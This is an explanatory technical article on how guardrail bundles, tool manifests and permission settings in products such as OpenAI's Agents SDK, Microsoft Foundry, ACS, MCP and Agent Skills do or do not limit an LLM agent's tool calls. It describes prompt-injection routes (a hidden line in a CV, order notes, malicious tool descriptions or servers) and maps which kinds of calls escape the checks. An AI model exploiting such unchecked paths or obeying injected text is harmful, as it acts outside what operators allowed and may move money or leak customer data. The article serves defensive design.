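# Guardrail bundles and tool manifests as limits on what LLM agents can do

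## How an LLM agent calls tools, and where a limit can be placed

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that also lets the model act by giving it a set of tools, such as a database query or a function that sends email. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured message containing the tool's name and arguments, and the program carries it out. Tool calls can move money, delete files and send private data out of a company, so the people who build and run agents write configuration to limit these calls.

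Some of that configuration consists of guardrails. A guardrail checks a prompt, tool call, tool result or answer and can allow, change or block it. A guardrail bundle is a named, versioned set of guardrails that an operator applies together to a model or an agent. Several vendors sell such bundles. A tool manifest is a machine-readable declaration of the tools a component offers or the powers it needs. Bundles and manifests limit an agent only if software reads them and blocks the calls that violate them, and only some of the agent's calls may pass through that software.

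A shop might run a customer-support agent with five tools: look up an order, issue a refund, send an email, read a file, and run a shell command (any command a person could type at the computer's terminal). The agent needs only the first three for its job. The other two came with the general-purpose software the shop built the agent on, and nobody removed them.

### One turn of the loop

The host is the application that runs the model, offers it tools and forwards its tool calls. In the shop's case, the file reader and the shell are part of the host. The other tools are in separate programs called MCP servers, which the host reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. The shop wrote the server for orders and refunds and got the one for email from an outside developer.

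A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, describe the sequence that follows in an agent of this kind, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page gives the messages:

1. The host asks each server for its list of tools. For every tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool expects. The host places these definitions in the model's context (the text the model reads before it produces anything), along with the customer's message and the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions.
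2. The model proposes a call: the order look-up tool, with the customer's order number. Nothing outside the model has happened yet.
3. The host forwards the call to the server that offers the tool, or declines to.
4. The tool runs, with whatever files, passwords and network access its own process has.
5. The result returns to the host, which adds it to the context, and the model reads it as more text.

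The model may now propose a refund and then an email to the customer. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the host stops it, for instance after a timeout or too many calls.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) largely leaves it to the host to police this loop. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) page makes the host responsible for security policies and user consent, and the MCP overview states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. The overview says hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but its key words are binding only in capitals, and this "must" is in lower case. The tools page uses a capitalised SHOULD when it says that a human should always be able to deny a call. A host that runs every call without asking anyone therefore goes against a recommendation but doesn't break a requirement.

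### Six places for a limit

An enforcement point is a place where software carries out a decision to allow or refuse a call. An operator might try to put a limit at six places along the path above, but not all of them are enforcement points.

The system prompt comes first, and companies usually put their rules there. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes customer-facing agents whose system prompts contain company policies, with preconditions for each call that changes something. The shop might write there that only orders less than 30 days old can be refunded and that the agent must never use the shell.

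A blunter option is to change the list of available tools. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, denying a tool by its bare name removes it from the model's context, while a rule against particular commands leaves the tool visible and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them, according to Anthropic's documentation. MCP servers can also shorten the list by returning only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. For the shop, removing the shell tool would stop the agent from running shell commands. Changing the list would do little to prevent bad refunds, because the agent needs the refund tool and the list can't distinguish good refunds from bad ones.

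A check before the call can do that, because it has access to the arguments. The host can compare the amount with a limit, or pause and ask a person. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, for example, passes each requested call through the operator's own scripts, then through rules, and in some cases through a function the developer supplies. The check may be ordinary code or another language model. *PolicyGuard* uses a model that reads the whole dialogue, so it can assess, for example, whether the customer turned down a replacement. This is slower than a coded rule. *NOMOS* (2026), which proposes fixed rules instead, reimplemented the method and measured a 74% increase in average running time on simulated airline conversations, compared with microseconds per decision for a coded rule. Coded rules can also take earlier steps into account. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*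 (2026) tracks which messages and tool results influenced a proposed action, so that a rule can refuse an outgoing email because a confidential file fed into it.

Many security practitioners would put the main limit here. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* covers guidance by authors from Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training body. They rank default deny at this point as the most critical pattern for securing agents. Under default deny, software refuses a call unless a rule allows it.

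The tool server can also refuse a call. MCP requires servers to validate inputs and control access, and the shop's refund server could check each request against the order database and reject a second refund for the same kettle. This refusal applies whichever host or model sent the call. Many servers do less. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes standard test environments for customer-service agents in which some tools are designed to execute any well-formed request, even if the written policy forbids it. Checking permissions only once also leaves a gap. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical support agent that checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker later compromises a third-party component and uses the stored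 approvals to reach billing and refunds.

Limits can also be placed below the tools, in the operating system and the network. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's own restrictions (a sandbox) and sending outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy. These limits matter most for the shell, because a check before the call covers only the text of a command, while a sandbox restricts what the command does when it runs. The University of Vermont's support page on Claude Code notes that the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the built-in file reader. If the shop blocked access to its customer records only in the sandbox settings, the shell could not open them but the file reader still could.

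The last place for a limit is a check on the tool's result before it enters the context. The NSA advises treating every tool output as untrusted and scanning it for hidden instructions, among other things. This check can keep a card number or a planted command from reaching the model, but it can't stop a refund, because the money has already been sent.

### Description, pre-approval, ceiling

Suppose the shop's configuration contains the line "allowed tools: look up an order, issue a refund, send an email". The effect of that line depends on the software that reads it.

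A stated limit may be only a description, which informs a person or a model but restricts nothing. MCP annotations, for example, are optional labels such as "read-only" that a tool's author writes. The protocol requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

A tool list may pre-approve the tools it names, which removes the confirmation prompt for them and leaves all the others callable. Allow rules in Claude Code work this way. Anthropic defines them as letting the program use a tool "without manual approval".

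Or it may be a ceiling, a declaration that software enforces, so that whatever the list omits is refused. Assume that the shop's host normally asks a person before every call:

| The line works as | Order look-up, refund, email | File reader, shell |
|---|---|---|
| a description | callable after a prompt | callable after a prompt |
| a pre-approval | callable with no prompt | callable after a prompt |
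| a ceiling | callable after a prompt | refused |

In the middle row, the host treats the line as a pre-approval. An operator who meant it to limit which tools the agent can use ends up with a less restricted agent than if they had configured nothing, because refunds no longer wait for a person's approval and the shell is still available. A lecture at UT Austin distinguishes what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval, and advises configuring each deliberately.

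The shop's line limits which tools the model can call, while the manifests in *AgentBound* limit what an MCP server can reach, such as files, network addresses and secrets. Bühler and colleagues took the idea from Android's app permissions, and their system runs each server inside an enforcement layer that blocks anything outside its manifest. A manifest for the shop's email server could allow it to connect only to the mail provider, but this would not stop the model from sending a foolish email.

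The standard rule for how low to set a ceiling is the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Having or using more than the job requires is over-privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out the principle as one of several for designing secure systems. By this standard the shop's agent should have neither the file reader nor the shell. Removing only the file reader would achieve little, since a shell can read files too. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access, which the support agent in the Australian guidance did not make.

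### Where unwanted calls come from

The model can make a mistake. *Reason Less, Verify More* describes one agent that cancels a non-refundable reservation and another that acts on a customer's unverified claim. The tool accepts the call, so no error appears. The operator sees a clean transcript and a satisfied customer, but the records are wrong. The shop's agent makes the same kind of mistake if it grants a refund because a customer lied about the kettle.

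Another source is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. In the shop's case, the text could arrive in an email or an order note. He suggests judging the possible damage by imagining that the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. By that test, anyone who can write an order note could run commands on the shop's computer, because the agent has a shell it never needed.

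The third source is a faulty or malicious tool. Its description or results may contain injected instructions, which act through the model like any other injection. Its own code may also cause harm even when the model makes no mistake. Bühler and colleagues show a published example of a maps server that looks harmless but covertly contacts an address other than the mapping service's. A server can also become harmful later, since the NSA warns that an approved server can often change what it does without triggering a new review.

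These sources call for limits in different places. If the outside developer's email server copies every message to a stranger, the model's call is correct and its arguments are ordinary, so the host's check would not catch the problem. Limiting the server's network access would stop the copying, but only if the server runs on the shop's own machines, because the shop's sandbox cannot restrict a remote server. The same limit would not prevent a mistaken refund, because the refund uses only powers the server legitimately has. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control cannot prevent misuse that stays within the permissions it grants.

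### Why the system prompt is not an enforcement point

A rule in the system prompt reaches the model as text, in the same context as the customer's message and the tool results. David C argues that current models have no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, because they only predict the next token (the next fragment of text). Training and formatting can make a model favour the operator's text but cannot guarantee it, so he recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. Even without an attacker, nothing in the prompt blocks a call once the model has proposed it. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts but not what the program permits.

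*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules written in a prompt "Pretty Please" requests. It accepts that some policies, such as "be generous to loyal customers," are too vague for code, but it objects to using a prompt when a precise rule, such as "no refunds above $200," and a hard mechanism are both available. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes delivering a policy to the agent from the agent's adherence to it and from enforcement. A system prompt delivers the policy and may improve adherence, but it does not enforce the policy.

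*NOMOS* stresses that moving a rule into code has a drawback, because an enforcement layer with no judgment executes any defects in the rule exactly as written. If the shop's policy counts 30 days from delivery but its programmer counts from purchase, the check will reject every valid claim made more than 30 days after purchase.

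## What product documents say guardrail bundles cover

The shop doesn't have to write all its checks from scratch. OpenAI and Microsoft both publish software for running sets of guardrails, and they document where in the agent's loop each check runs. OpenAI Guardrails is a library that wraps calls to a model. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, has its own guardrails. Microsoft offers guardrails in Foundry, its cloud platform for models and agents. In June 2026 it also released the Agent Control Specification, a format for writing an agent's rules once and using them in any host.

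### OpenAI Guardrails

A bundle in this library is a configuration file. OpenAI's *Runtime*, the reference for the Python code, defines an object called ConfigBundle, which holds a list of guardrails with their settings, a version number and a few options for running them. The version number identifies the file format, so the shop can't use it to check which revision of its rules is live. A second object, PipelineBundles, groups up to three ConfigBundles, one for each stage of a model call. A developer can leave out any stage but must supply at least one.

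In OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the preflight stage runs before the model call and might mask personal data. The input stage runs in parallel with the model call and might check for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules. The output stage runs on the text the model generates.

None of these stages is a tool call. For agents, OpenAI supplies GuardrailAgent, which reads the same file and runs prompt-injection detection before and after each tool call. It runs every other guardrail only at the agent's input and output. If the shop adds a check for card numbers to its output stage, the check covers the agent's closing message to the customer, but not a card number the agent sends in an email using the email tool.

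When a guardrail finds a violation, it triggers a tripwire. By default, the library then raises an exception, an error that stops the program unless the developer has written code to handle it. OpenAI's *Tripwires* also documents a `suppress_tripwire` option, which makes the library return the model's response together with the results of the checks. The developer's code must then go through the results and act on them, or the guardrail only records violations without stopping anything. For tool violations, GuardrailAgent by default blocks the offending call or result but lets the agent carry on and explain the problem to the user. A separate setting halts the run instead.

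A check can also fail to finish, for example because its settings name a model that doesn't exist. By default, the library then reports that no tripwire triggered, and the request proceeds. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", although in ordinary security terms the check fails open. The stricter "Fail-Secure Mode" raises an exception instead. The library does flag the result of a check that didn't finish, so a program that looks for the flag can tell it from a pass. The library also runs only the guardrails written for the type of content at hand, such as plain text. If there are none, it returns an empty list of results, and a program that only searches the list for violations will find none even though nothing was checked.

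### The Agents SDK

In the Agents SDK, the developer writes each check as a function and attaches it to an agent or a tool, which determines when it runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* states that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool guardrails only on the function tools they are attached to. A function tool is a function in the developer's own program that has been registered as a tool.

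These rules start to matter if the shop splits its agent into a reception agent, which reads each message, and a refund agent, which takes over refund requests through what the SDK calls a handoff. An input guardrail on the refund agent would never run, because that agent isn't first in the chain. An output guardrail on the reception agent wouldn't run either when the refund agent writes the final reply. For such workflows, OpenAI advises putting the validation next to the tool that has the side effect, which for the shop means on the refund tool.

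Several kinds of call bypass tool guardrails altogether. *Guardrails*, an April 2026 copy of OpenAI's Python guide, lists them:

- Handoffs, which have their own route through the SDK.
- Hosted tools, which include web search, file search, the code interpreter, image generation and hosted MCP tools.
- Built-in execution tools, which control a computer, run shell commands or apply patches to files.

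A developer can also wrap a whole agent as a tool for another agent. The Python guide says this wrapper has no direct option for tool guardrails. Function tools inside the wrapped agent can still have their own guardrails.

Tool guardrails can't check hosted MCP tools because the calls never pass through the shop's program. OpenAI's guide to MCP in the SDK explains that OpenAI's own service contacts the remote server, instead of the developer's code. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* recommends local or private MCP servers when the developer's own software should control filtering or approvals. Among the built-in tools, a local shell does run on the shop's own machine, but the SDK doesn't send its calls through the tool guardrails. The shop could therefore put a check on every function tool it wrote and still have none on its most dangerous tool.

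The JavaScript and Python editions of the SDK agree on most of this, and the differences between their guides have narrowed. The March 2026 version of OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the JavaScript guide, lists hosted tools and the built-in computer, shell and patch tools as exceptions but doesn't mention handoffs. OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition from May, adds handoffs and agents wrapped as tools, so its list matches the Python guide's.

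Arcjet, which sells security checks for agents, reviewed OpenAI's documentation on 25 September 2026 and reports that tool guardrails now also work on tools from local MCP servers, if the developer configures them there. The other exceptions remain. Arcjet has a commercial reason to point out gaps in OpenAI's product, but it also acknowledges that its own add-on for the SDK does not cover hosted tools, handoffs or any MCP servers.

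#### Why a check can trigger too late

In both editions, an input guardrail starts at the same time as the agent by default, and both guides warn that the agent may already have run tools by the time a parallel guardrail triggers. For example, a customer's message to the shop might contain a jailbreak and a demand for a refund. While the guardrail checks the message with a small, fast model, the agent's main model reads the same message and proposes a refund, and the SDK runs the refund tool. When the small model then reports a jailbreak, the tripwire triggers and the SDK cancels the run, but the refund has already gone through.

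A setting fixes this by making the agent wait until the guardrail has finished. OpenAI leaves it off by default because waiting delays every request. Output guardrails don't have this setting. They always run after the agent has finished, so they can't stop any tool call in that run.

A guardrail can run exactly where the documentation promises and still block the wrong messages. A sample guardrail in the JavaScript guide is meant to stop a customer-support agent from doing people's maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so the tripwire triggers when the small model classifies the message as *not* homework. Anyone who copied the sample would block ordinary customers and let the homework through. The error appears in both the March and May versions, while the Python sample and the one in *Guardrails and human review* have the condition right.

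### Guardrails in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft defines a Foundry guardrail as a named collection of controls. Each control specifies a risk, such as violence or an attack in the user's prompt, the points at which to scan for it, and what to do on finding it. Classification models, trained to recognise each kind of content, do the scanning. Foundry has four intervention points:

- user input, the prompt someone sends to the model or agent;
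- tool call, the action and data the agent proposes to send to a tool;
- tool response, the content that comes back;
- output, the final answer.

The two tool points work only for agents. In June 2026 Microsoft still marked both as previews, along with agent guardrails as a whole. The guardrails apply only to agents built in Foundry's Agent Service. A company can use Foundry's control plane to register agents built elsewhere, but the guardrails don't cover them.

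#### The replacement rule

A model in Foundry has a guardrail, and an agent that uses the model can have another. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent's guardrail "fully overrides" the model's instead of adding to it.

Microsoft illustrates the rule with a violence filter. The model's guardrail sets violence detection to High for user input and output. The agent's guardrail sets it to Low at those two points and has no violence control for tool calls or tool responses. The model's High setting has no effect anywhere in the agent, so Foundry scans the user's message and the final answer for violence at the Low setting. It doesn't scan tool calls, including the content sent to the tool, and it doesn't scan tool responses.

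Microsoft's documentation leaves it unclear whether Low is the weaker setting. According to its table of severity levels, Low flags content "at low severity and above", which should catch the most, yet the table labels it "least restrictive". High flags only the most severe content but is labeled "most restrictive". If the descriptions are right and the labels wrong, the agent in the example checks messages more strictly than its model would have, while its tool calls go unscanned. Microsoft's configuration guide advises operators to begin restrictively, with higher thresholds, which is consistent with the labels. An operator would have to send test messages to find out which setting is stricter.

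An agent inherits its model's guardrail unless someone assigns it a different one, so assigning a guardrail can remove checks. Suppose the shop's agent inherits a guardrail that checks tool responses for injected instructions. If someone then assigns it a guardrail that has a control for personal data but none for injection, the agent loses the injection check. Most customers can't delete the controls for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm on user input and output, though they can change the settings. The tool points have no such minimum, as the violence example shows.

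Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about what happens when an operator removes an agent's assigned guardrail. According to the configuration guide, the agent goes back to Microsoft's default guardrail. According to the overview, an agent without its own guardrail uses its model's guardrail, and gets the default only if the model has it or someone assigns it explicitly.

The two pages also conflict on spotlighting, a defence against prompt injection that marks text from outside sources so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. The overview lists spotlighting as unsupported for agents, so a control that uses it has no effect on them even though it appears in the guardrail. But Microsoft says in its instructions for Foundry's guided set-up that Foundry enables spotlighting when the operator answers that the agent calls external tools. Either one of the pages is out of date or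 the set-up adds a control that does nothing.

#### Outside the Agent Service

If a developer writes the agent loop and uses Foundry only for the model, the tool points aren't available, and the remaining checks depend on how the developer formats each request. In the chat interface, the scans for violence and similar content cover the latest user message. The scan for injected instructions in documents covers only text that the developer has tagged as a document, so it misses untagged tool results. The application can also replace the deployment's guardrail for a single call by naming another of the operator's guardrails in the request header. Naming a guardrail that doesn't exist produces an error.

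Microsoft estimates that each intervention point adds 50 to 100 milliseconds of latency. If that applies every time a scan runs, a kettle refund with three tool calls would need eight scans (one for the customer's message, two for each tool call and one for the answer), adding 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. Microsoft suggests starting with only the essential controls where traffic is heavy, which gives operators a reason to leave out the scans on tool calls.

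### The Agent Control Specification

Each product's rules above are tied to one vendor's software. Microsoft presented the Agent Control Specification (ACS) as a way to write rules once, in a manifest that any host can load. The manifest names the policies and the points in the agent's loop where each applies. At each point, the host pauses and sends ACS a snapshot, a structured record of what the agent is doing and what has happened so far. ACS then evaluates the policy and returns a verdict.

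Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* sets out eight points at which the host can ask:

| Point | When the host asks |
|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | before a session starts |
| `input` | once the user's input is ready |
| `pre_model_call` | before the model receives a request |
| `post_model_call` | after the model responds |
| `pre_tool_call` | before a tool runs |
| `post_tool_call` | after the tool's result is available |
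| `output` | before the final answer goes out |
| `agent_shutdown` | before the session closes |

At launch, ACS had four verdicts. "Allow" and "warn" both let the action proceed, but "warn" also records a warning. "Deny" means the host must block the action, and "escalate" means the host must send it to a person or system that can approve it. Policies could also redact text as a side effect of a verdict. In the later documentation, redaction is part of a fifth verdict, "transform", which gives the host an altered version of the text or arguments to use instead of the original. ACS is still in public preview, and Microsoft warns that details of the manifest may change.

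Microsoft's example is an agent that must not send email outside the company. The manifest attaches one policy to `pre_tool_call`, written in Rego, a language for expressing access rules as code. When the host submits a proposed email to an outside address, ACS returns "deny". Python and JavaScript programs that load the same manifest get the same result. The shop would need a different rule, since its customers are all outside the company. That rule could allow email only to the address on the order, but the host would then have to include that address in the snapshot.

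ACS handles failure in the opposite way to OpenAI Guardrails. If an error occurs while it evaluates a policy, it returns "deny" with a reason code reserved for such errors. If a policy returns "escalate" and the host has no approval system, the host must refuse the action.

All of this depends on the host. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the guide to the core code, ACS only issues verdicts, and the host enforces them. ACS also keeps no memory between calls that could affect a later verdict. If the agent has read a confidential file and the host leaves that out of the snapshot, a policy against emailing confidential material can't take it into account. If the host runs a tool without calling ACS, ACS issues no verdict on that tool's use.

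A host may also cover only some of the eight points. agentgateway (2026) documents a gateway that sits on the network between agents and the services they use. It matches the gateway's existing guardrails to four points: before and after model calls, and before and after tool calls. Something else has to handle startup, input, output and shutdown. The gateway applies the tool points only to MCP traffic. The shop's shell is part of its host, so a shell command would not reach the gateway as an MCP call.

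### Which calls each product checks

The table below compares the products by kind of call. "Checked" assumes the operator has configured a check at that point and, for ACS, that the host requests a verdict there. "Undocumented" means the documents discussed above do not establish whether that kind of call is checked.

| Path | OpenAI Guardrails, with GuardrailAgent | Agents SDK | Foundry agent guardrail | ACS |
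|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | checked | checked, first agent only | checked | checked |
| Function tool | checked, for prompt injection only | checked | checked (preview) | checked |
| Local MCP tool | undocumented | checked, according to Arcjet | undocumented | checked |
| Hosted tool | undocumented | unchecked | undocumented | undocumented |
| Built-in shell or computer tool | undocumented | unchecked | undocumented | checked |
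| Handoff to another agent | undocumented | unchecked | undocumented | undocumented |
| Final answer | checked | checked, last agent only | checked | checked |

OpenAI describes GuardrailAgent's injection check as running on each tool call and names no exceptions. But GuardrailAgent replaces the ordinary agent in the Agents SDK, and the SDK's own tool guardrails skip hosted and built-in tools, so the check may not reach them either. Foundry's entries are also uncertain, because the overview doesn't distinguish between kinds of tool.

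The ACS specification calls for a check before a tool runs, but a host can't pause a call to a hosted tool, because the call takes place on another company's servers. At best, the host could inspect the request to the model beforehand and refuse to offer the tool.

Throughout the table, guardrails cover messages and final answers, but their coverage of tool calls depends on the kind of tool. AWS warns of a similar gap in systems with several agents, where guardrails on each agent's model don't inspect the data that passes between agents at the tool layer. It recommends validating data wherever it enters or leaves an agent.

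### Checks on content and checks on authority

Even a call that passes through a guardrail may get the wrong kind of check. Content checks look for harmful, private or manipulative text, while authority checks determine whether this agent may make this call, for this user, at this time. Suppose the shop's agent proposes to refund an order that is 60 days old, when the limit is 30. The call contains an order number and an amount. Filters for violence, personal data and jailbreaks will all pass it because nothing is wrong with the text. Arcjet describes the same confusion in a team that adds an input guardrail and then wonders why its refund tool still ran.

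Most ready-made checks in these products concern content. Foundry's list of risks includes hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence, prompt attacks, copyrighted text and code, and personal data. The examples for OpenAI Guardrails include moderation, URL filtering, personal data and jailbreaks.

Two checks come closer to judging the action itself. OpenAI's injection detection tests whether tool calls fit what the user wants, and Foundry has a "task adherence" control that the guided set-up recommends for agents that can send emails or modify records. Both should help when a planted instruction diverts the agent from the user's request. They would do less about the late refund, which breaks the shop's policy but is what the customer asked for.

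Documentation is a better guide to authority checks than to content checks. Given the same manifest, snapshot and answers from outside services, ACS always returns the same verdict, so a reader of the policy can work out which calls ACS will refuse. For a content check, the documents specify where a classifier is supposed to run, but how often it misses an attack or blocks a legitimate request depends on the classifier and the traffic. Microsoft's configuration guide tells operators to attack their own set-up in tests and to repeat their measurements after every change.

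Microsoft's argument for ACS is that neither classifiers nor general policy engines were enough by themselves. Classifiers often receive isolated text, with no information about which tool is about to run. General policy engines decide whether a given user may take a given action, but they don't represent an agent's loop or when to step in. Ordinary access control also treats permissions as fixed, while an agent's permissions may need to change during a conversation. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely use a credential for the messaging service Slack to post a meeting summary until it has read a confidential document. ACS policies can use both the conversation's history, which the host can supply, and a classifier's findings.

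The operator still has to write the rule. OpenAI's most detailed description of an authority check, in *Guardrails and human review*, is for agents that do authorised security testing. Before each sensitive call, the developer's software should compare the target, the action, the arguments, the caller's identity and the time with the written scope of the job. It should refuse anything outside the scope, pause unclear cases for a person, and block the call if the reviewer doesn't answer. The shop could use the same design with the order, the amount, the customer and the purchase date. OpenAI adds that applications built with the SDK don't automatically get the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, so developers have to build their own.

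The SDK lets a developer mark a tool as needing approval. The run then stops before the tool executes and waits for the application's decision. In OpenAI's sample, the run stops when a support agent tries to cancel an order, but the next lines of code approve every waiting call in a loop without asking anyone.

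## What tool manifests declare, and which of them restrict anything

Guardrails examine calls while the agent is running. A tool manifest is written beforehand, often by someone other than the operator. For instance, the outside developer wrote the definition of the shop's email tool. The main published formats are MCP's tool definitions, the header of an Agent Skill (a folder of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them), and WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. Most fields in these formats only give information to the model or the host and don't restrict what the agent can do.

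### MCP tool definitions

An MCP tool definition must include a name, description and input schema, and can also include a display title, icons, a schema for the results, and annotations. The model uses the description to decide when to call the tool, so a phrase like "for orders less than 30 days old" may influence what the model proposes but can't block a call.

Of these fields, only the input schema can stop a call. It is written in JSON Schema, which lets an author require an argument, fix its type or cap a number. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate their inputs and gives an out-of-range value as an example of an error they should report. It also recommends that the host pass such errors to the model so that it can correct itself. After the server rejects a $500 refund, the shop's agent might therefore propose a $200 refund, or three $200 refunds that total more than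 the rejected one.

The annotations are four yes-or-no labels. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the protocol's C# software kit, defines them and tells hosts what to assume when one is missing:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may be destructive, not just additions | true |
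| `idempotentHint` | repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | it deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as web search does | true |

A host should therefore assume by default that an unlabelled tool may destroy data and reach outsiders. These defaults apply to most tools, since *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856. Any value a tool's author sets either repeats the default or makes the tool look safer, so if a host follows the defaults, an annotation can remove a confirmation prompt but never add one.

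A March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) reports that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. On a host that ignores them, an explicit `destructiveHint: true` can still make it prompt the user. In either case, an annotation protects a user only if the host prompts because of it, as *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out.

A developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so MCP has a rule against trusting labels from untrusted servers. According to the blog post, this rule was a compromise. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a host could use a label it can't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore labels from untrusted servers altogether. The specification kept the labels, called them all hints, and left each host to decide how much weight to give them. In practice, most hosts treat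 a server as trusted once it is installed. On such a host, the shop began trusting the outside developer's labels when it installed his email server.

Accurate labels can mislead too. `destructiveHint` separates destructive changes from additive ones. A refund adds a transaction and an email adds a message, so an honest author could mark both tools as non-destructive. A host that prompts only for destructive tools would then run both without prompting.

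The labels also describe one tool at a time, while the risk depends on the combination of tools the agent has. The blog post cites programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The shop's agent has all three because it looks up customers' orders, reads notes that strangers wrote, and sends email. By March 2026, MCP contributors had five open proposals for new annotations or related features, several meant to help a host detect such combinations. The post still advises anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox.

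### The allowed-tools field in Agent Skills

A skill's main file, SKILL.md, opens with a header that Agent Skills' *Specification* requires to include a name and a description. Optional fields are a licence, a compatibility note, free-form metadata, and `allowed-tools`. The compatibility note can list network access as a requirement, but it is free text and does not change what the skill is permitted to do.

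The specification defines `allowed-tools` as a list of tools "that are pre-approved to run" and marks the field as experimental, with support that may vary between agents. It has no rule for refusing tools missing from the list and no field for forbidden tools. The field can be mistaken for a complete list of permitted tools because of its name and because the specification's summary table describes it as "pre-approved tools the skill may use". Willison (2025) called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and cited this field as an example.

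If the shop downloads a refund skill written by a stranger, and the skill's header lists the shell, the stranger has asked for shell commands to run without the shop's approval. A host that honours the field will run them without prompting, and the stranger may be the one who benefits.

Anthropic's Agent SDK has a similarly named option, `allowed_tools`, and its documentation is clearer that listing a tool only pre-approves it. Anthropic warns that the agent can still run shell commands and edit files if a developer lists only the file reader but turns on the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

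A developer who wants something closer to a hard limit can combine the list with a mode called `dontAsk`, which refuses calls that would otherwise prompt for approval, though an installed add-on can still approve some calls. Calls that never needed a prompt, such as read-only shell commands and file reads inside the working directory, still run even if the list doesn't name them. If the shop listed its three tools and chose this mode, the agent could still read any file in its working directory. The shop would have to deny the file reader and the shell by name to remove them.

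### WebMCP labels

The shop could also use WebMCP to put a refund tool on its website for customers' own browser agents to use. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft and not a W3C standard, and Chrome offers the feature as an origin trial, in which websites sign up to test it.

In its advice to websites, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends three labels:

- `readOnlyHint`, for tools that don't change state.
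- `untrustedContentHint`, for tools that return content from users or other outside sources.
- `consequentialHint`, for significant or irreversible actions such as transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask for confirmation.

The last of these labels suits a refund better than MCP's `destructiveHint` because it describes the stakes of an action, whether or not the action deletes anything. But the website writes the label, and it has an effect only if the software on the customer's side acts on it.

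Chrome's guidance on trust is looser than MCP's rule. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns agent builders about malicious manifests, in which a website hides instructions in tool names, parameters or descriptions. But it also advises them to assume that a tool changes state unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise, and a hostile site controls both. If the site marks a payment tool as read-only, an agent that follows this advice literally may skip the confirmation. Chrome does recommend other protections, such as limiting the agent to websites relevant to the task and having a second model compare each proposed call with the user's request.

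Labels that increase caution are safer to act on, because if a site falsely marks a harmless tool as consequential, the user just sees an unnecessary prompt. A false `readOnlyHint` or a missing `untrustedContentHint` is dangerous, but a host can guard against both by never relaxing its checks because of a label. According to the documentation for agent-browser, a program that lets agents operate a browser, labels from a page cannot bypass the program's controls, and consequential operations need confirmation under the host's own policy.

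Even when `untrustedContentHint` is accurate, its effect depends on the agent. Chrome advises builders to mention the label in the system prompt and to use spotlighting on the labeled content, but neither measure blocks a call.

WebMCP has one setting that restricts access, `exposedTo`. By default, other websites can't see or use a page's tools, but the page's developer can use `exposedTo` to admit particular sites. The setting doesn't limit what an agent on an admitted site does with the tools.

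### Two manifests for the shop

The shop might define its refund tool for MCP like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order less than 30 days old.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "maximum": 200 }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true }
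}
```

It might also write a skill that explains how to handle broken goods:

```yaml
---
name: broken-goods
description: Use when a customer reports a broken item.
allowed-tools: look_up_order issue_refund send_email
---
Refund only orders less than 30 days old. Never use the shell.
```

The table shows the effect each manifest has on its own. It assumes that the refund server checks calls against its schema, and that the host normally asks a person before every call but honours `allowed-tools`.

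| Proposed call | With the MCP definition | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| refund of $500 | server refuses | no prompt |
| refund with no order number | server refuses | no prompt |
| $50 refund on a 60-day-old order | prompt | no prompt |
| second $50 refund for the same kettle | prompt | no prompt |
| email to a stranger | prompt | no prompt |
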